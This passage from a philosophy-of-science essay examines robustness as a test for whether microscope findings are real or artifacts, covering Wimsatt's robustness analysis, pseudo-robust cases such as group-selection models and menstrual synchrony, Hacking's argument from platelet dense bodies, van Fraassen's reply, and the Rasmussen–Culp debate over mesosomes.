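By the late 1960s many laboratories had reported mesosomes in many species, and it was natural to treat this agreement as evidence that they were real. William Wimsatt, a philosopher of biology at the University of Chicago, developed an influential account of when such agreement should be trusted. *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (Wimsatt 1981) takes its examples from physics, psychology and evolutionary biology, but microscopists face the same problem of distinguishing an object's real features from artifacts of the methods used to study it.

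Wimsatt owed the idea mainly to two people. Richard Levins, a mathematical ecologist, worked with population models that all contained simplifications he knew to be false, so any result might have come from a simplification. He therefore treated the same problem with several models that simplified it differently, and trusted the results they shared. "Our truth is the intersection of independent lies," he wrote in 1966. Donald Campbell, a psychologist, had a similar problem with tests of human characteristics, none of which was good enough to be the standard for the rest. He recommended measuring each characteristic in several ways that had different faults, and called this triangulation. Wimsatt wrote his 1981 paper for a volume in Campbell's honour.

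### The four steps

Wimsatt describes robustness analysis as a procedure with four steps:

1. Examine a variety of independent ways of deriving, identifying or measuring something.
2. Look for whatever stays the same across their results.
3. Find out how wide a range of methods the agreement covers and what conditions it depends on.
4. Explain the cases that matter where the agreement breaks down.

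He calls whatever stays the same "robust". The "ways" may be different senses, instruments, experiments, psychological tests or mathematical models.

Wimsatt intended the analysis to continue after the second step, when several methods have given the same answer. In a later chapter for *Characterizing the Robustness of Science* (Soler, Trizio and colleagues, 2012), he explains that the analysis uses the failures and limits of robustness as well as its successes.

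The mesosome counts in *Streptococcus faecalis* illustrate the difference. Thin sections and freeze fractures agreed closely for cells fixed with glutaraldehyde, and a researcher who stopped there would have concluded that two techniques confirmed the organelle. The third step is to vary the conditions until the agreement fails, as it did when Higgins and Daneo-Moore left out the fixative. They also attempted the fourth step, explaining the failure, but their explanation, the path of the crack, turned out to be wrong. The four steps do not guarantee a correct explanation, but they do require researchers to explain the disagreement.

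A real object can also fail the second step. Wimsatt takes an example from Campbell about spacecraft pictures of Mars. To bring out faint detail, scientists combined many images, so random noise averaged out and anything present in every image grew stronger. The procedure removed Deimos, one of the planet's moons, because it was never in the same place twice. The scientists knew Deimos was there, so they could adjust the program to follow its motion and restore it to the picture. Without that knowledge, they would have had no reason to look for a moon in what the program had discarded.

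Wimsatt regards mismatches between instruments as an opportunity to learn. Suppose two instruments give different results for what a researcher believes to be one object. Either there are two objects, or the instruments interact differently with the same one. In the second case, a researcher who finds the cause of the difference learns about the instruments' biases and can then correct the estimate of the object. Wimsatt adds that how much researchers can learn this way depends on how much they already know about the object and the instruments.

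### Chains and alternatives

The argument for trusting agreement comes from reliability theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to predict when a machine will fail. Wimsatt applies it to reasoning. Suppose that a conclusion depends on a chain of m steps, that each step has the same probability p of going wrong, and that a failure at one step makes a failure at another neither more nor less likely. The chain succeeds only if every step succeeds. Each step does so with probability 1 − p, so we multiply that number by itself m times:

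probability that the chain succeeds = (1 − p)^m

Now suppose instead that there are m separate routes to the conclusion, any one of which would be enough. The conclusion loses its support only if all of them fail, and each fails with probability p:

probability that all the alternatives fail = p^m

With p = 0.1 and m = 3, the chain succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, so it fails about 27% of the time, compared with 10% for a single component. If the three components are alternatives, they all fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1% of the time.

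Wimsatt concludes from this that if an error can enter at any link, an argument is weaker than its weakest link, not equal to it in strength as the proverb says. A conclusion with several independent derivations is more reliable than the strongest of them. He thinks this counts against rebuilding a scientific theory on as few axioms as possible. With fewer axioms, derivations tend to become longer and alternative derivations disappear, and both changes make the conclusions less reliable if mistakes are possible. The physicist Richard Feynman had said that physicists work in a "Babylonian" manner, keeping many connected results in mind and deriving each from whichever others they remember. Wimsatt's formulas suggest why this approach suits people who make mistakes.

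Preparing and imaging a conventional thin section is a chain in this sense. Suppose, for illustration, that fixing, dehydrating, embedding, cutting, staining and imaging each had a 10% chance of introducing an artifact. A specimen would then get through all six steps without one only 53% of the time. Whatever the real figures, the risk accumulates with each step. A microscopist can do each step more carefully, or can image the same structure with a second method that omits the steps most likely to have introduced an artifact.

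The second result depends heavily on the assumption that failures are independent. If the three steps of the chain always failed together, the chain would fail 10% of the time instead of 27%, a modest difference. But if the three alternatives always failed together, they would fail 10% of the time, a hundred times more often than the formula predicts, and the second and third would add nothing to the first. Most real cases fall between independence and always failing together, and calculating their failure rates requires a probability model of the shared error. Wimsatt states the assumption openly and regards failures of independence as one of the most important problems in the study of robustness.

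The errors have to be independent. The philosopher Markus Eronen points out in *Robustness and Reality* that a mercury thermometer and one that measures radiation will give closely correlated readings, because both respond to temperature. They are useful as a pair because they work on different physical principles, so whatever causes an error in one is unlikely to affect the other in the same way.

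Eronen also adopts the philosopher Brett Calcott's condition that each method must be right more often than wrong. The need for this condition is easy to miss in Wimsatt's second formula, because p^m shrinks as m grows even when p is large. Suppose that each of three independent methods is right only 40% of the time, whether or not a structure is present. If the structure is absent, all three will wrongly report it with probability 0.6^3 = 0.216. If it is present, all three will correctly report it with probability 0.4^3 = 0.064. Three reports of the structure are therefore stronger evidence that it is absent than that it is present.

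### Coinciding boundaries

Wimsatt also proposes robustness as a criterion for what is real. His simplest example is a table. Its edges are in roughly the same place whether we look at it, touch it or knock on it, and he thinks this is the main reason we believe we are perceiving a table and not an illusion. Few illusions could mislead all the senses in the same way. Dreams and drug-induced hallucinations can involve several senses at once, but they do not stay consistent over time or across observers, so they fail a wider version of the same test. Ian Hacking later made a similar argument about dense bodies in blood platelets, which appear under microscopes that work on different physical principles.

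Seventeenth-century philosophers held that shape and size are in objects themselves, while colour and taste depend on the perceiver. Wimsatt observes that shape and size are the qualities we can detect with more than one sense. He suspects this is why the philosophers located them in the object, since a quality that both sight and touch reveal is hard to explain as a product of either sense alone.

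Much of the criterion's appeal is that a researcher with only one way of measuring a quantity has nothing to check the measurement against. Any error in the method becomes part of what the researcher believes about the quantity. Some philosophers accepted a version of this and defined each quantity by the operation that measures it, so that two ways of measuring temperature would measure two different quantities. Campbell objected that scientists could then not say that their instruments are imperfect, though they plainly know this and spend much of their time improving them. If each method is a fallible way of measuring something separate from it, then having several is an advantage. Referees seem to agree. Soler notes in introducing the 2012 volume that they often hold back a paper until its authors have obtained the result in a second way.

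Agreement can also come from the tests themselves, and in 1959 Campbell and Donald Fiske devised a way to check for this in psychology. The researcher measures several traits, each by several methods, and checks how all the measurements correlate. They have convergent validity if different methods agree when measuring the same trait, and discriminant validity if measurements of different traits do not correlate too strongly.

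Suppose psychologists measure sociability and diligence, each with a questionnaire and with friends' ratings. If the two measures of sociability correlate at 0.6, they converge. But if the questionnaire scores for sociability and diligence correlate at 0.8, the questionnaire is probably recording something else, such as a willingness to describe oneself favourably. Wimsatt treats convergent validity as a form of robustness and discriminant validity as a safeguard against agreement that comes from a shared method. Campbell and Fiske found that very few of the traits psychologists had proposed did well on both.

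Two decades after the technique was published, the journal that had published it asked Fiske to review more than 2,000 papers citing it. Wimsatt reports in his 2012 chapter that most of them did not use the technique, and that the results of those that did were very disappointing. Wimsatt suspected that in personality research it is hard to separate the phenomenon from the tool used to analyze it, and Fiske agreed. Wimsatt thinks the same difficulty produced the mesosome, which he accepts was an artifact of preparation.

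The mesosome also suggests a limit to discriminant tests, because a method can respond to a real difference and still misrepresent what differs. Higgins and Daneo-Moore's measurements of mesosome size clearly changed with the drugs they gave the cells, even though the fixative had created the mesosomes.

### Twelve models of group selection

Wimsatt calls agreement between methods that only seem independent "pseudo-robustness", and he found a case in his own field. Natural selection usually works through differences between individuals, but a trait might also spread because groups that have it do better than groups that lack it, even if it is a disadvantage to the individual. Most leading evolutionary theorists of the 1970s thought this process, called group selection, was too weak to matter. Twelve mathematical models seemed to support them. They all allowed for group selection in principle,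 but nearly all predicted that it would be significant only under extreme conditions that rarely occur in nature.

Michael Wade then set group selection against individual selection in laboratory populations of flour beetles. Group selection overwhelmed individual selection in the opposite direction over a wide range of conditions. This result conflicted with the models, so Wade reexamined them and, in a review published in 1978, identified five common assumptions. Every model made at least three of these assumptions, and five models made all of them. According to Wimsatt, each assumption is biologically false and, on its own, makes group selection look much weaker than it is.

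One assumption was that a single gene controls the trait, whereas Wade's experiments showed individual and group selection both acting on traits that depend on many genes. Another was that the two always act in opposite directions, which is untenable for such traits. A third amounted to blending inheritance for groups, so that differences between them would disappear before selection could act on them. A fourth let groups differ in how long they lasted but not in how fast they produced new groups, although biologists since Darwin had known that differences in reproduction matter far more to selection than those in lifespan.

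Every model made at least three of the five assumptions, so any two models must have shared at least one. If the twelve models had been independent and each had a 10% chance of being wrong, Wimsatt's formula would put the chance that all of them were wrong at one in a trillion. But because the models shared false assumptions, having twelve of them added very little evidence. Their agreement looked robust because they differed in many other assumptions.

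Wimsatt attributes the modellers' shared assumptions to a habit of thought. The assumptions did not come from a common opinion about group selection, since some of the modellers were sympathetic to it. They regarded a group as a collection of individuals and simplified its surroundings accordingly, and each simplification seemed harmless from that point of view. Wimsatt classes this as a failure of discriminant validity in which the shared method was reductionism. As a remedy, he later recommended checking a model's assumptions at the levels above and below the one it describes, since a simplification that looks reasonable for individuals may be plainly wrong for groups.

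The case shows that the models gave the theorists' general conclusion much less support than they seemed to. It does not prove that conclusion wrong, because experiments on laboratory beetles cannot establish how often group selection matters in nature. A thirteenth model built in the same way would have agreed with the other twelve. Wade found the error because he used a different kind of method and took its disagreement with the models seriously.

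### Synchronised menstrual cycles

One of Wimsatt's examples of a robust entity has not held up well since 1981. Campbell had proposed that a social group is real if different ways of finding its boundaries agree. Wimsatt illustrated this with a 1971 study by the psychologist Martha McClintock. By his account, McClintock followed 135 women in college dormitories, whose menstrual cycles began at random times and varied in length. After several months, their cycles had fallen into 17 synchronised groups, each made up of the women who spent most time together. Wimsatt concluded that an observer could identify the groups either from the women's cycles or from a map of their friendships.

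In *A Critical Review of Menstrual Synchrony Research*, Wilson (1992) assessed McClintock's study and the attempts to repeat it. Two further studies had reported synchrony among friends and roommates, and two experiments had reported it in women who had an extract of another woman's underarm secretions applied to their upper lips. Four other studies had found no synchrony. All of these studies used McClintock's basic design, in which researchers calculate the number of days between two women's periods at the start of the study and again some months later, and count a decrease as synchrony.

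Wilson argues that this design can produce synchrony from cycles that have no effect on each other. In his example, one woman has a 30-day cycle and a first recorded period on day 5, and another has a 28-day cycle and a first period on day 13. Their periods start eight days apart, then six, four, two and none. A researcher who stopped after five periods would report perfect synchrony, but the gap then widens again and reaches ten days by the tenth period. About half of all pairs should start out converging like this, so in a small sample followed for a few months, a large majority can easily converge. In one of the experiments, four of the five women converged with the donor. If each had an even chance of converging, at least four of the five would do so about 19% of the time.

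Two other errors push the results in the same direction. Depending on the date when recording starts, a researcher may compare the wrong pair of periods and overstate the initial gap. Wilson calculates that, without correction, this will happen in about 22% of pairs. Researchers also tended to drop women with irregular cycles, whose periods drift furthest apart. Wilson's team found that the average gap grew by about 15 days across 59 pairs of sorority roommates, but by less than one day among the 26 pairs in which both women had cycles of ordinary length.

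Wilson concludes that none of the studies or experiments demonstrated synchrony. His review is not neutral, since his own team had conducted two of the negative studies. At least one of his corrections is also debatable. In the experiment with five women, he matched one woman's periods to different periods of the donor's, which changed their final gap from 0 days to 28, even though the woman's last recorded period began on the same day as one of the donor's. This correction accounts for most of his change to the experiment's average, but his point about small samples does not depend on it.

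Later evidence has mostly gone against menstrual synchrony. Researchers who followed 186 women in Chinese dormitories for over a year did not find it, nor did others who spent five months in Polish ones. Schank, in *Do Human Menstrual Cycle Pheromones Exist*, also reports that he and McClintock could not reproduce her earlier finding that odours from female rats shorten or lengthen the cycles of other females. *Menstrual synchrony between mothers and daughters and between roommates* does report significant synchrony in mothers and daughters who lived together. According to Scientific American, nearly half of papers find no effect, so counting papers would not settle the question. But the positive studies have been heavily criticised for their design and statistics, and The Conversation's *Do women's periods really synch when they spend time together?* calls the evidence against human synchrony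 overwhelming.

If synchrony does not occur, the friendships were still real, but the cycles were never a second way of detecting them. Even if it does occur, the design Wilson describes would have been a weak test of whether cycles can reveal friendships, because the researchers started with women who lived together or were friends and then compared their cycles. To detect the groups independently, someone who knew nothing about the friendships would have had to sort the women by their cycles alone and then compare those groups with the social map.

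The five positive results that Wilson reviewed look like a case of pseudo-robustness. They came from different universities, and the experiments with underarm extract seem very different from observations of roommates, but all five relied on the same comparison of dates. Wilson exposed the problem by doing what Wimsatt's third and fourth steps require. He compared the positive and negative studies on seven points, such as sample size and the age of the women, and the only consistent difference was that the negative studies reported trouble with irregular cycles. He then looked for an explanation and found part of it in how researchers had handled those cycles. Wimsatt's method, if all its steps are carried out, is therefore a good way to discover that his own example fails.

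### Eronen's defence, and degrees of reality

Cases like these make it hard to maintain that whatever is robust is real. Eronen defends a more careful claim, that the more robust something is, the more justification scientists have for believing it is real. He defines a thing as robust for a particular scientific community at a particular time, to the extent that the community can detect, measure, derive or produce it, or use it to explain other things, in a variety of independent ways. No single one of these is necessary. For example, nobody can produce a supernova, but astronomers can be confident that supernovae exist because they can study them in other ways.

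Eronen distinguishes this from the agreement between models that interested Levins. Models of one system often share their main assumptions, and philosophers on both sides of the debate about them accept that their agreement cannot establish what exists without some empirical support. The twelve models of group selection are a case of agreement between models, so they do not count directly against Eronen's claim, which is mainly about different ways of detecting or measuring a thing. The mesosome, which he calls the classic case of pseudo-robustness, does bear on that claim.

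His main example comes from research on vision. In 1969 Horace Barlow and William Levick were recording from nerve cells in the retinas of cats when they found three unusual ones among hundreds. These cells responded slowly, and their firing rose steadily as the light grew brighter. The researchers had identified them by only one technique, and no theory accounted for them. They wrote that it would be risky to treat the cells as a distinct type. Decades later, in a separate line of research, scientists found rare retinal cells that contain their own light-sensitive pigment and respond even when signals from the rods and cones are blocked. These are very probably the cells that Barlow and Levick saw. Researchers can now identify them by staining for the pigment, by electrical recording and by disabling genes, and the cells help to explain how the body clock follows day and night.

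Eronen's account fits this history well. Barlow and Levick were right to be cautious, even though the cells were real, because they had only one weak line of evidence. Eronen's account also allows other sources of justification, so a single method that has proved extremely reliable could be enough.

It is less clear what the account implies about a microscopist who believed in mesosomes in 1968. Eronen suggests that phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off, was perhaps never robust, because the apparently different ways of detecting it depended on shared, unsupported assumptions. If we treat the mesosome the same way, robustness gave the microscopist no justification, but the microscopist could not have known this until somebody discovered what the fixative did. If apparent independence is enough, the microscopist was justified but mistaken. A fallible criterion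 can allow for that, but then it gives little protection against an artifact that is still convincing. Eronen does advise that the methods should not share any doubtful or unconfirmed assumption. In 1968 that advice would have directed attention to fixation, which nearly all the evidence for mesosomes had in common.

Wimsatt and Eronen also disagree about whether reality comes in degrees. Robustness does, since a thing may be detectable in two ways or in twenty, and some ways are more reliable than others. Wimsatt later accepted that if robustness is the criterion of reality, reality must come in degrees too. This sounds odd, and many philosophers would reject it. Cats had the same retinal cells in 1969 as they have now, and the cells did not become more real as researchers found new ways to detect them. Eronen avoids the problem by saying that our justification for believing a thing is real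 comes in degrees.

Wimsatt could reply that how real a thing is depends on how many ways there are to detect it, including those nobody has tried yet. That number does not change when somebody invents a new instrument. But then nobody knows how real anything is in his sense, since nobody knows how many methods remain to be discovered. Researchers deciding whether to believe in a structure can use only the methods they have, so Eronen's version is more useful to them.

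## Hacking's argument from physically different microscopes

Wimsatt's account covers any way of detecting, measuring or deriving something. Ian Hacking, a Canadian philosopher of science, made a narrower argument about microscopes. In *Microscopes*, a chapter of *Representing and Intervening*, Hacking (1983) asks why biologists believe what their instruments show them. Optical theory is only a small part of his answer. He observes that few biologists know much optics, yet with practice they learn to tell an artifact from a real structure.

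Heinz Post gave Hacking an example from the field emission microscope, which produces images of large molecules. Its users at first took the images for shadows, formed where the molecules absorbed radiation. Physicists later decided that the images came from diffraction, the bending and spreading of waves around an obstacle. The users went on trusting the images, so Hacking concludes that their trust had not come from their theory of how the images formed. The example does not show that their trust was justified, so Hacking turns to an experiment on blood platelets to make that case.

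### The dense bodies in blood platelets

Platelets are blood cells that clump together to stop bleeding. A low-power electron microscope shows a few dark dots inside each one. Microscopists named these dots dense bodies because they are dense to electrons. The dots seemed to change as the cells developed or became diseased, so researchers guessed that they had some function. But the dots might equally have been artifacts of the electron microscope. Hacking learned about the problem in the laboratory of Richard Skaer, who expected to show that they were artifacts.

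The experiment used slices of platelets mounted on a tiny metal grid, with a capital letter marking each square. The experimenters made electron micrographs of the slices and chose specimens in which the dots formed a striking pattern. They then prepared those specimens for fluorescence microscopy, in which a dye absorbs light of one colour and emits another. The microscope blocks the original light so that only the dye's light forms the image. The letters let the experimenters find the same square again, and so the same piece of the same cell.

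Both sets of pictures showed the same grid, general cell structure and arrangement of dots. After about five minutes with the finished micrographs, Skaer saw that he had been wrong.

The comparison was possible because a low-resolution electron microscope and a good light microscope have about the same power. A dense body is about 150 nanometres across, too small for a light microscope to show its shape, but a single glowing object of that size still appears as a blurred spot. Hacking mentions that some techniques do not show the dense bodies. This need not be evidence against the bodies being real, since a technique can only register structures with the property it responds to.

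### The argument from coincidence

We can set out Hacking's argument in four steps:

1. Two kinds of microscope show dots in the same arrangement in the same platelets, in one pair of pictures after another.
2. The microscopes form their images by unrelated physical processes. In one, electrons pass through the specimen, and in the other, a dye re-emits light.
3. If the dots were artifacts of these processes, their agreement would be a "preposterous coincidence".
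4. The dots are therefore real structures in the cell.

The argument is strong largely because the dots appear in the same arrangement under both microscopes. Suppose that a platelet contains six dots and that a light microscope can distinguish 100 positions within it, a cautious figure for a cell three micrometres across. Six dots can be placed in 100 positions in about 1.2 billion ways, so if the second microscope scattered six false dots at random, the chance that they would match the positions of the first six would be about one in 1.2 billion. Two microscopes that each showed some dots somewhere would provide much weaker evidence, because specks of dirt are common.

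The calculation assumes that artifacts fall at random. But a thick patch in the slice might both stop more electrons and hold more dye. The two images would then match even if there were no separate body at that spot. The dots would still correspond to something in the slice, so the instruments alone would not have produced them.

Hacking says that nobody in a laboratory goes through this reasoning. The microscopist looks at the pairs of pictures, and that settles the matter. Hacking also distinguishes his argument from a much broader one that philosophers use to defend scientific realism, the view that successful theories are at least roughly true. According to the broader argument, it would be a miracle if false theories predicted so much correctly. Miller, in *What is Hacking's Argument for Entity Realism?*, describes the standard objection, Larry Laudan's long list of past theories that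 were successful but false.

Hacking gives four reasons why his argument is narrower. It does not move from an observational vocabulary to a theoretical one, because "dense body" means only a thing that looks dark in an electron microscope. It does not rest on explanation, since saying that some definite but unknown kind of thing is responsible for the dots does not explain them. It involves no theory that predicts a wide range of phenomena. Finally, it concerns whether dots already seen on a micrograph come from the instrument or the specimen, while the general debate is over whether something like an electron is real or only a useful tool for thinking.

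That last difference is his best defense against Laudan's objection. Even if theories of blood clotting change, the dots will still be in the same places in both sets of pictures. It also means that in each case the structure could turn out to be real or an artifact, and Skaer had expected an artifact.

The claim that the argument does not rest on explanation is harder to accept. Hacking prefers one hypothesis because the agreement would be expected if it were true and astonishing if it were false. Many philosophers would call that an inference to the best explanation. Miller discusses a similar question about Hacking's better-known argument that electrons are real because physicists can spray them at things and use them as tools. Hacking denies that he infers the reality of electrons from this success, but Miller thinks we can still read the argument as an inference of that kind. Miller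 holds that such an inference gets its force from background knowledge and not from a general rule. This fits the platelets well, because the agreement of two microscopes is surprising only to someone who knows how each can go wrong.

### The lettered grid

Skaer's experiment used the grid to find the same spot twice, but Hacking also builds an argument on the grid itself. Its makers draw a large grid in pen and ink, with a letter in each square. They reduce the drawing photographically and deposit metal on the result. The finished disc is barely visible to the naked eye, but almost any microscope shows the squares and letters of the original drawing. Hacking argues that to deny the disc has this structure, we would have to believe that a dozen unrelated physical processes all happen to make something else look like a grid.

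Because the grid's structure is known, a microscopist can use it to calibrate an instrument, just as a technician tests a balance with a known weight before weighing an unknown object. An instrument that bends the grid's straight lines or merges neighbouring letters has failed the test. A platelet cannot be used this way, because nobody knows beforehand what the image of its interior should look like.

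But the microscopist has to know that the makers succeeded. Hacking writes that we know what the grid is like because we made it that way, and that we know the process is reliable because we can check the results with a microscope. Someone who doubts microscopes will not accept this check. Hacking can answer that many kinds of microscope give the same result, which brings back the argument from coincidence. He could also say that the reduction can stop at any size, and that wherever the letters are large enough to read with the naked eye, they are in the right places. The doubter would then have to suppose that photographic reduction starts to fail just when the letters become too small to read unaided.

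A good image of the grid is no evidence about how preparation affects a cell, because the disc needs no fixing, drying or staining, and a vacuum does not harm it. To calibrate the preparation in the same way, bacteriologists would have needed a bacterium whose internal structure they already knew. The grid is also an easy test of imaging, since its sharp metal edges stand out far better than most parts of a cell.

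### Needles, chemistry and conviction

Hacking's advice to anyone who wants to understand microscopes is "Don't just peer: interfere". His example is microinjection. The microscopist makes a fine glass needle under the microscope, pushes it into a chosen part of a cell, and sees it jerk through the cell wall, or sees the cell burst if the push is clumsy. When the microscopist turns a screw on a plunger, which is large enough to see and handle without a microscope, fluid oozes from the needle's tip.

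This provides evidence that a second picture would not, because the microscopist decides when and where the change will happen, and the image changes accordingly. A flaw in the lens or a stray reflection would not change when the microscopist turns the screw. The cell can also be alive and free of fixative at the time, so microinjection can guard against some artifacts of preparation as well as those of imaging.

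However, it works only on parts of a cell that are large enough to see and hit. Nobody could have injected a mesosome in a living bacterium. Higgins and Daneo-Moore also intervened, using drugs, but they saw the effect only after fixation. An intervention is much better evidence when the experimenter can watch the result before preparing the cell.

Hacking thinks microscopy also needs biochemistry. He recalls a lecture by the molecular biologist Gunther Stent about the cover of *Life* magazine for 17 March 1947, which carried an electron micrograph labelled as the first photograph of the gene. Stent said the title made no sense at the time, because nobody knew enough about genes to say what the picture showed. Similarly, agreement between microscopes may persuade us that a dot is there, but it does not show what the dot is made of or what it does.

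Hacking therefore says that coincidence is only one element of the case for believing what microscopes show. He finds it compelling, but it combines with theoretical understanding and other kinds of experiment. He also does not think it is conclusive. For example, someone who sees dark patches on a hot road from several viewpoints, always in the same place, will conclude that they are puddles and not a mirage, and will occasionally be mistaken.

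Biochemists have since identified much of what the dense bodies, now usually called dense granules, contain. Dupuis, Bordet and colleagues (2020), in *Platelet δ-Storage Pool Disease*, report that the granules store very concentrated calcium, most of the platelet's ADP (a small molecule that makes other platelets clump) and nearly all the serotonin in the circulation. The calcium helps make them opaque to electrons. In Hermansky–Pudlak syndrome, an inherited disorder that causes bleeding, electron microscopy shows almost no dense granules in the platelets, and chemical tests show a shortage of serotonin and ADP. Mesosomes had no comparable chemical identity.

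### One slice under two microscopes

As Hacking describes the experiment, both microscopes examined the same slice. This leaves a gap between the third and fourth steps of his argument. It would be a preposterous coincidence if the two imaging processes produced the same dots as artifacts, but if preparation had put the dots in the slice, as it put mesosomes into sections of bacteria, we would expect both microscopes to show them.

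Hacking knew that preparation can mislead. He warns that most dyes used on cells are poisons, so a microscopist may be looking at a damaged cell with structures that the treatment produced. In his general account of microscopy, an image is a map of the interactions between the specimen and the radiation. Even an accurate map therefore shows the specimen as it was when the radiation reached it, after any preparation.

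Using separate slices would have weakened the argument in another way. The matching arrangement is impressive because the experimenters compared the dots one by one, which they could do only with a single piece of a single cell. Any changes the preparation had made to that piece were therefore present under both microscopes. If they had prepared two samples differently, they would have been looking at different platelets and could have compared the dots only by features like their number and size. One way around this is to observe a living cell first and then prepare the same cell for the electron microscope.

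The objection applies less to the dense bodies than to most structures, because the electron microscope shows them without a stain. Hacking says they need no preparation at all, which is not quite true. In the procedure Dupuis and colleagues describe, technicians spin the blood to separate the platelets, let some settle on a thin plastic film, rinse them briefly in water and dry them in air. They don't use the fixative, solvent, resin, knife or stain that a conventional thin section requires. A fixative such as glutaraldehyde makes the dense bodies harder to find, because it darkens the rest of the platelet.

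The slices in Hacking's account are a little puzzling. Dupuis and colleagues credit Skaer and his co-workers with the first comparison of this kind, published in 1981, but say it used whole platelets. The fluorescent dye was mepacrine, which collects in the dense bodies. If Hacking had this experiment in mind, nobody embedded or cut the platelets, and drying was the treatment most likely to have created a shared artifact.

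Drying can create dots because dissolved salts become more concentrated as water evaporates, and may crystallise. *Evaluation of the utility of air-dried whole mounts for quantitative electron microprobe* (1977) reports that air-drying could leave sodium chloride crystals on the film and the platelets. The researchers found no crystals in the calcium-rich material of the dense bodies. This makes it less likely that the bodies were salt deposits, although a deposit need not be crystalline.

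Observations of undried platelets provide stronger evidence. Costa (1977), in *In situ observation of dense-body release from hydrated human platelets*, kept the cells wet inside an electron microscope and still saw the bodies. When Costa added thrombin, an enzyme that activates platelets, the cells released the bodies one after another, and those that remained hardly moved. *Transformation and motility of human platelets* describes light microscopy of living platelets from ten people as they spread on glass. The researchers watched whole dense bodies leave the cell, using either a technique that makes differences in refraction visible or the glow of mepacrine. These cells had not been fixed, dried or sliced, so they had not undergone the preparation that might have misled Skaer.

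Patients with Hermansky–Pudlak syndrome provide a useful control, because almost no dense bodies appear in their platelets after the usual preparation. This alone would not be decisive, since their platelets might lack some substance that forms dots when a normal platelet dries. The observations of living and wet cells make that explanation very unlikely.

Different methods consistently show that platelets contain dense bodies, but microscopists still disagree about how many. According to Dupuis and colleagues, one laboratory's normal range for adults is 1.2 to 4.0 per platelet, while another's is 4.9 to 8.2 for men. Imaging of frozen platelets gave an average of 5.5, and a method that reconstructs the cell in three dimensions gave 8.0. Some of the variation comes from deciding which dark spots to count, since dried platelets may also contain fuzzy balls and chains of small beads. One difference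 is that thrombin makes platelets release dense bodies but not these other structures.

### Van Fraassen's reply

Bas van Fraassen rejects the conclusion for a different reason. His position, constructive empiricism, is that science aims at theories that are correct about everything observable, and that accepting a theory requires believing only that much. By "observable" he means visible to humans without instruments. The moons of Jupiter qualify, since an astronaut could go and look at them, but a platelet does not. He holds that a scientist can work with the theory that platelets contain dense bodies while remaining undecided about whether the bodies exist, and he does not deny that they do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism*, the view has few adherents but remains highly influential.

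Hacking restated his case in an essay for *Images of Science*, a 1985 collection about van Fraassen's work, and van Fraassen replied in the same volume. Van Fraassen argued that different microscopes produce similar images because designers look for similarities between the images from different instruments, refine the instruments to bring those similarities out, and discard what does not persist. After enough of this selection, he argued, we should expect similar images, so their similarity is no sign of an unseen object behind them.

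*Microscopes* itself provides some support for this. Hacking describes years of work on prototypes before a new instrument is ready to sell, and says users learn to disregard the false fringes some microscopes produce.

A realist can answer that selection explains why the instruments agree on the specimens used to develop them, but not why they agree on a new one. Suppose a manufacturer adjusts two thermometers until they agree in ice and in boiling water. If both then read 37 degrees in a bath whose temperature nobody has measured, the earlier adjustment does not explain that agreement. Similarly, no designer knew where the dots would be in Skaer's platelets, so nobody could have built those positions into both microscopes, and Skaer had no wish to make the pictures match.

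Van Fraassen's reply is stronger when researchers adjust the method on the specimen they are studying. If a microscopist changes the stain, focus and exposure until a second picture resembles the first, those changes have produced some of the agreement. The same can happen in preparation if a laboratory keeps only the fixation recipe that gives the expected structure. Choosing the settings before seeing the first picture would remove much of this suspicion.

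Van Fraassen can also accept the realist's point about new specimens and still reject the conclusion. The theory that platelets contain dense bodies predicts that the two images will match, and they do. On his view, the match is a reason to accept the theory, but we do not have to explain every regularity by something we cannot observe. In 2001 he went further and argued that even light is unobservable. *Constructive empiricism*, a discussion of his work, explains his comparison of microscope images to a rainbow. Everyone sees the colours, but no coloured arch hangs in the sky, and he urges us to treat microscope images with the same caution.

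A realist would point out that a rainbow moves when the observer does, so two people standing apart will place it in front of different hills. Skaer's dots, however, stayed in the same part of the platelet when he changed microscopes. Van Fraassen can still decline to believe in dense bodies by treating the stable position as one more regularity among images. William Seager, a philosopher who tries to improve van Fraassen's reply, calls that reply formally correct but fundamentally unsatisfying. Seager compares working within a theory to entering a virtual reality. His analogy covers Hacking's needles as well as his pictures, since a person in a virtual world can handle its objects skilfully without believing that they exist.

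Microscopists can ask whether something is an artifact without resolving this dispute. A researcher who is undecided about everything too small to see must still predict which dots will still appear when the method changes. Mesosomes disappeared when microscopists switched from chemical fixation to fast freezing, and a constructive empiricist has as much reason as a realist to want to know that beforehand. Hacking concedes that a reader could count what a light microscope shows as observable and keep the rest of van Fraassen's philosophy.

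Adam Toon argued in 2014 that an instrument can become part of its user's perception. He asks us to imagine a Martian with a microscope built into its head. We would say that the Martian perceives the tiny things it detects, and Toon thinks it should make no difference that a human's microscope is outside the head. If he is right, van Fraassen's boundary between observable and unobservable is in the wrong place.

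Critics answer that this suits some instruments better than others. It is natural to say that we see the specimen through a simple optical microscope, because there is no picture inside the lens to inspect. An atomic force microscope moves a fine tip across a surface while a computer turns the movements into an image. Its user looks at that image and has to interpret it. The electron micrographs in Skaer's experiment were also pictures that someone had to interpret.

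## Rasmussen's case against robustness and Culp's defence

Hacking built his argument on the dense bodies, which turned out to be real. In his 1993 paper "Facts, Artifacts, and Mesosomes", Nicolas Rasmussen, a historian and philosopher of biology, used the mesosome, which turned out to be an artifact, to test whether robustness can tell real structures from artifacts. He concluded that it cannot. Sylvia Culp, a philosopher at Western Michigan University, replied a year later that the same case supports robustness. Much of their disagreement is about which years of research to count and what it means for scientists to use a principle.

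### Fifteen years of agreement

According to Culp's *Defending Robustness* (1994), Rasmussen argued that electron microscopists spent some fifteen years preparing bacteria by various techniques and interpreting the micrographs as evidence for mesosomes, before finally deciding that those techniques had produced the mesosomes. Rasmussen concluded, Culp reports, that microscopists had not used robustness to "decide reliably between conflicting observations" and would not have been warranted in using it. The second conclusion is more damaging because it implies that robustness would have misled microscopists, not just that they neglected it.

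Nederbragt (2003), in *Strategies to improve the reliability of a theory*, lists the considerations that Rasmussen found microscopists had relied on. They checked their instruments against theory, compared new pictures with those from established procedures, and compared the results of independent methods. They also relied on practicality, aesthetic judgement, and inferences about what a structure was for.

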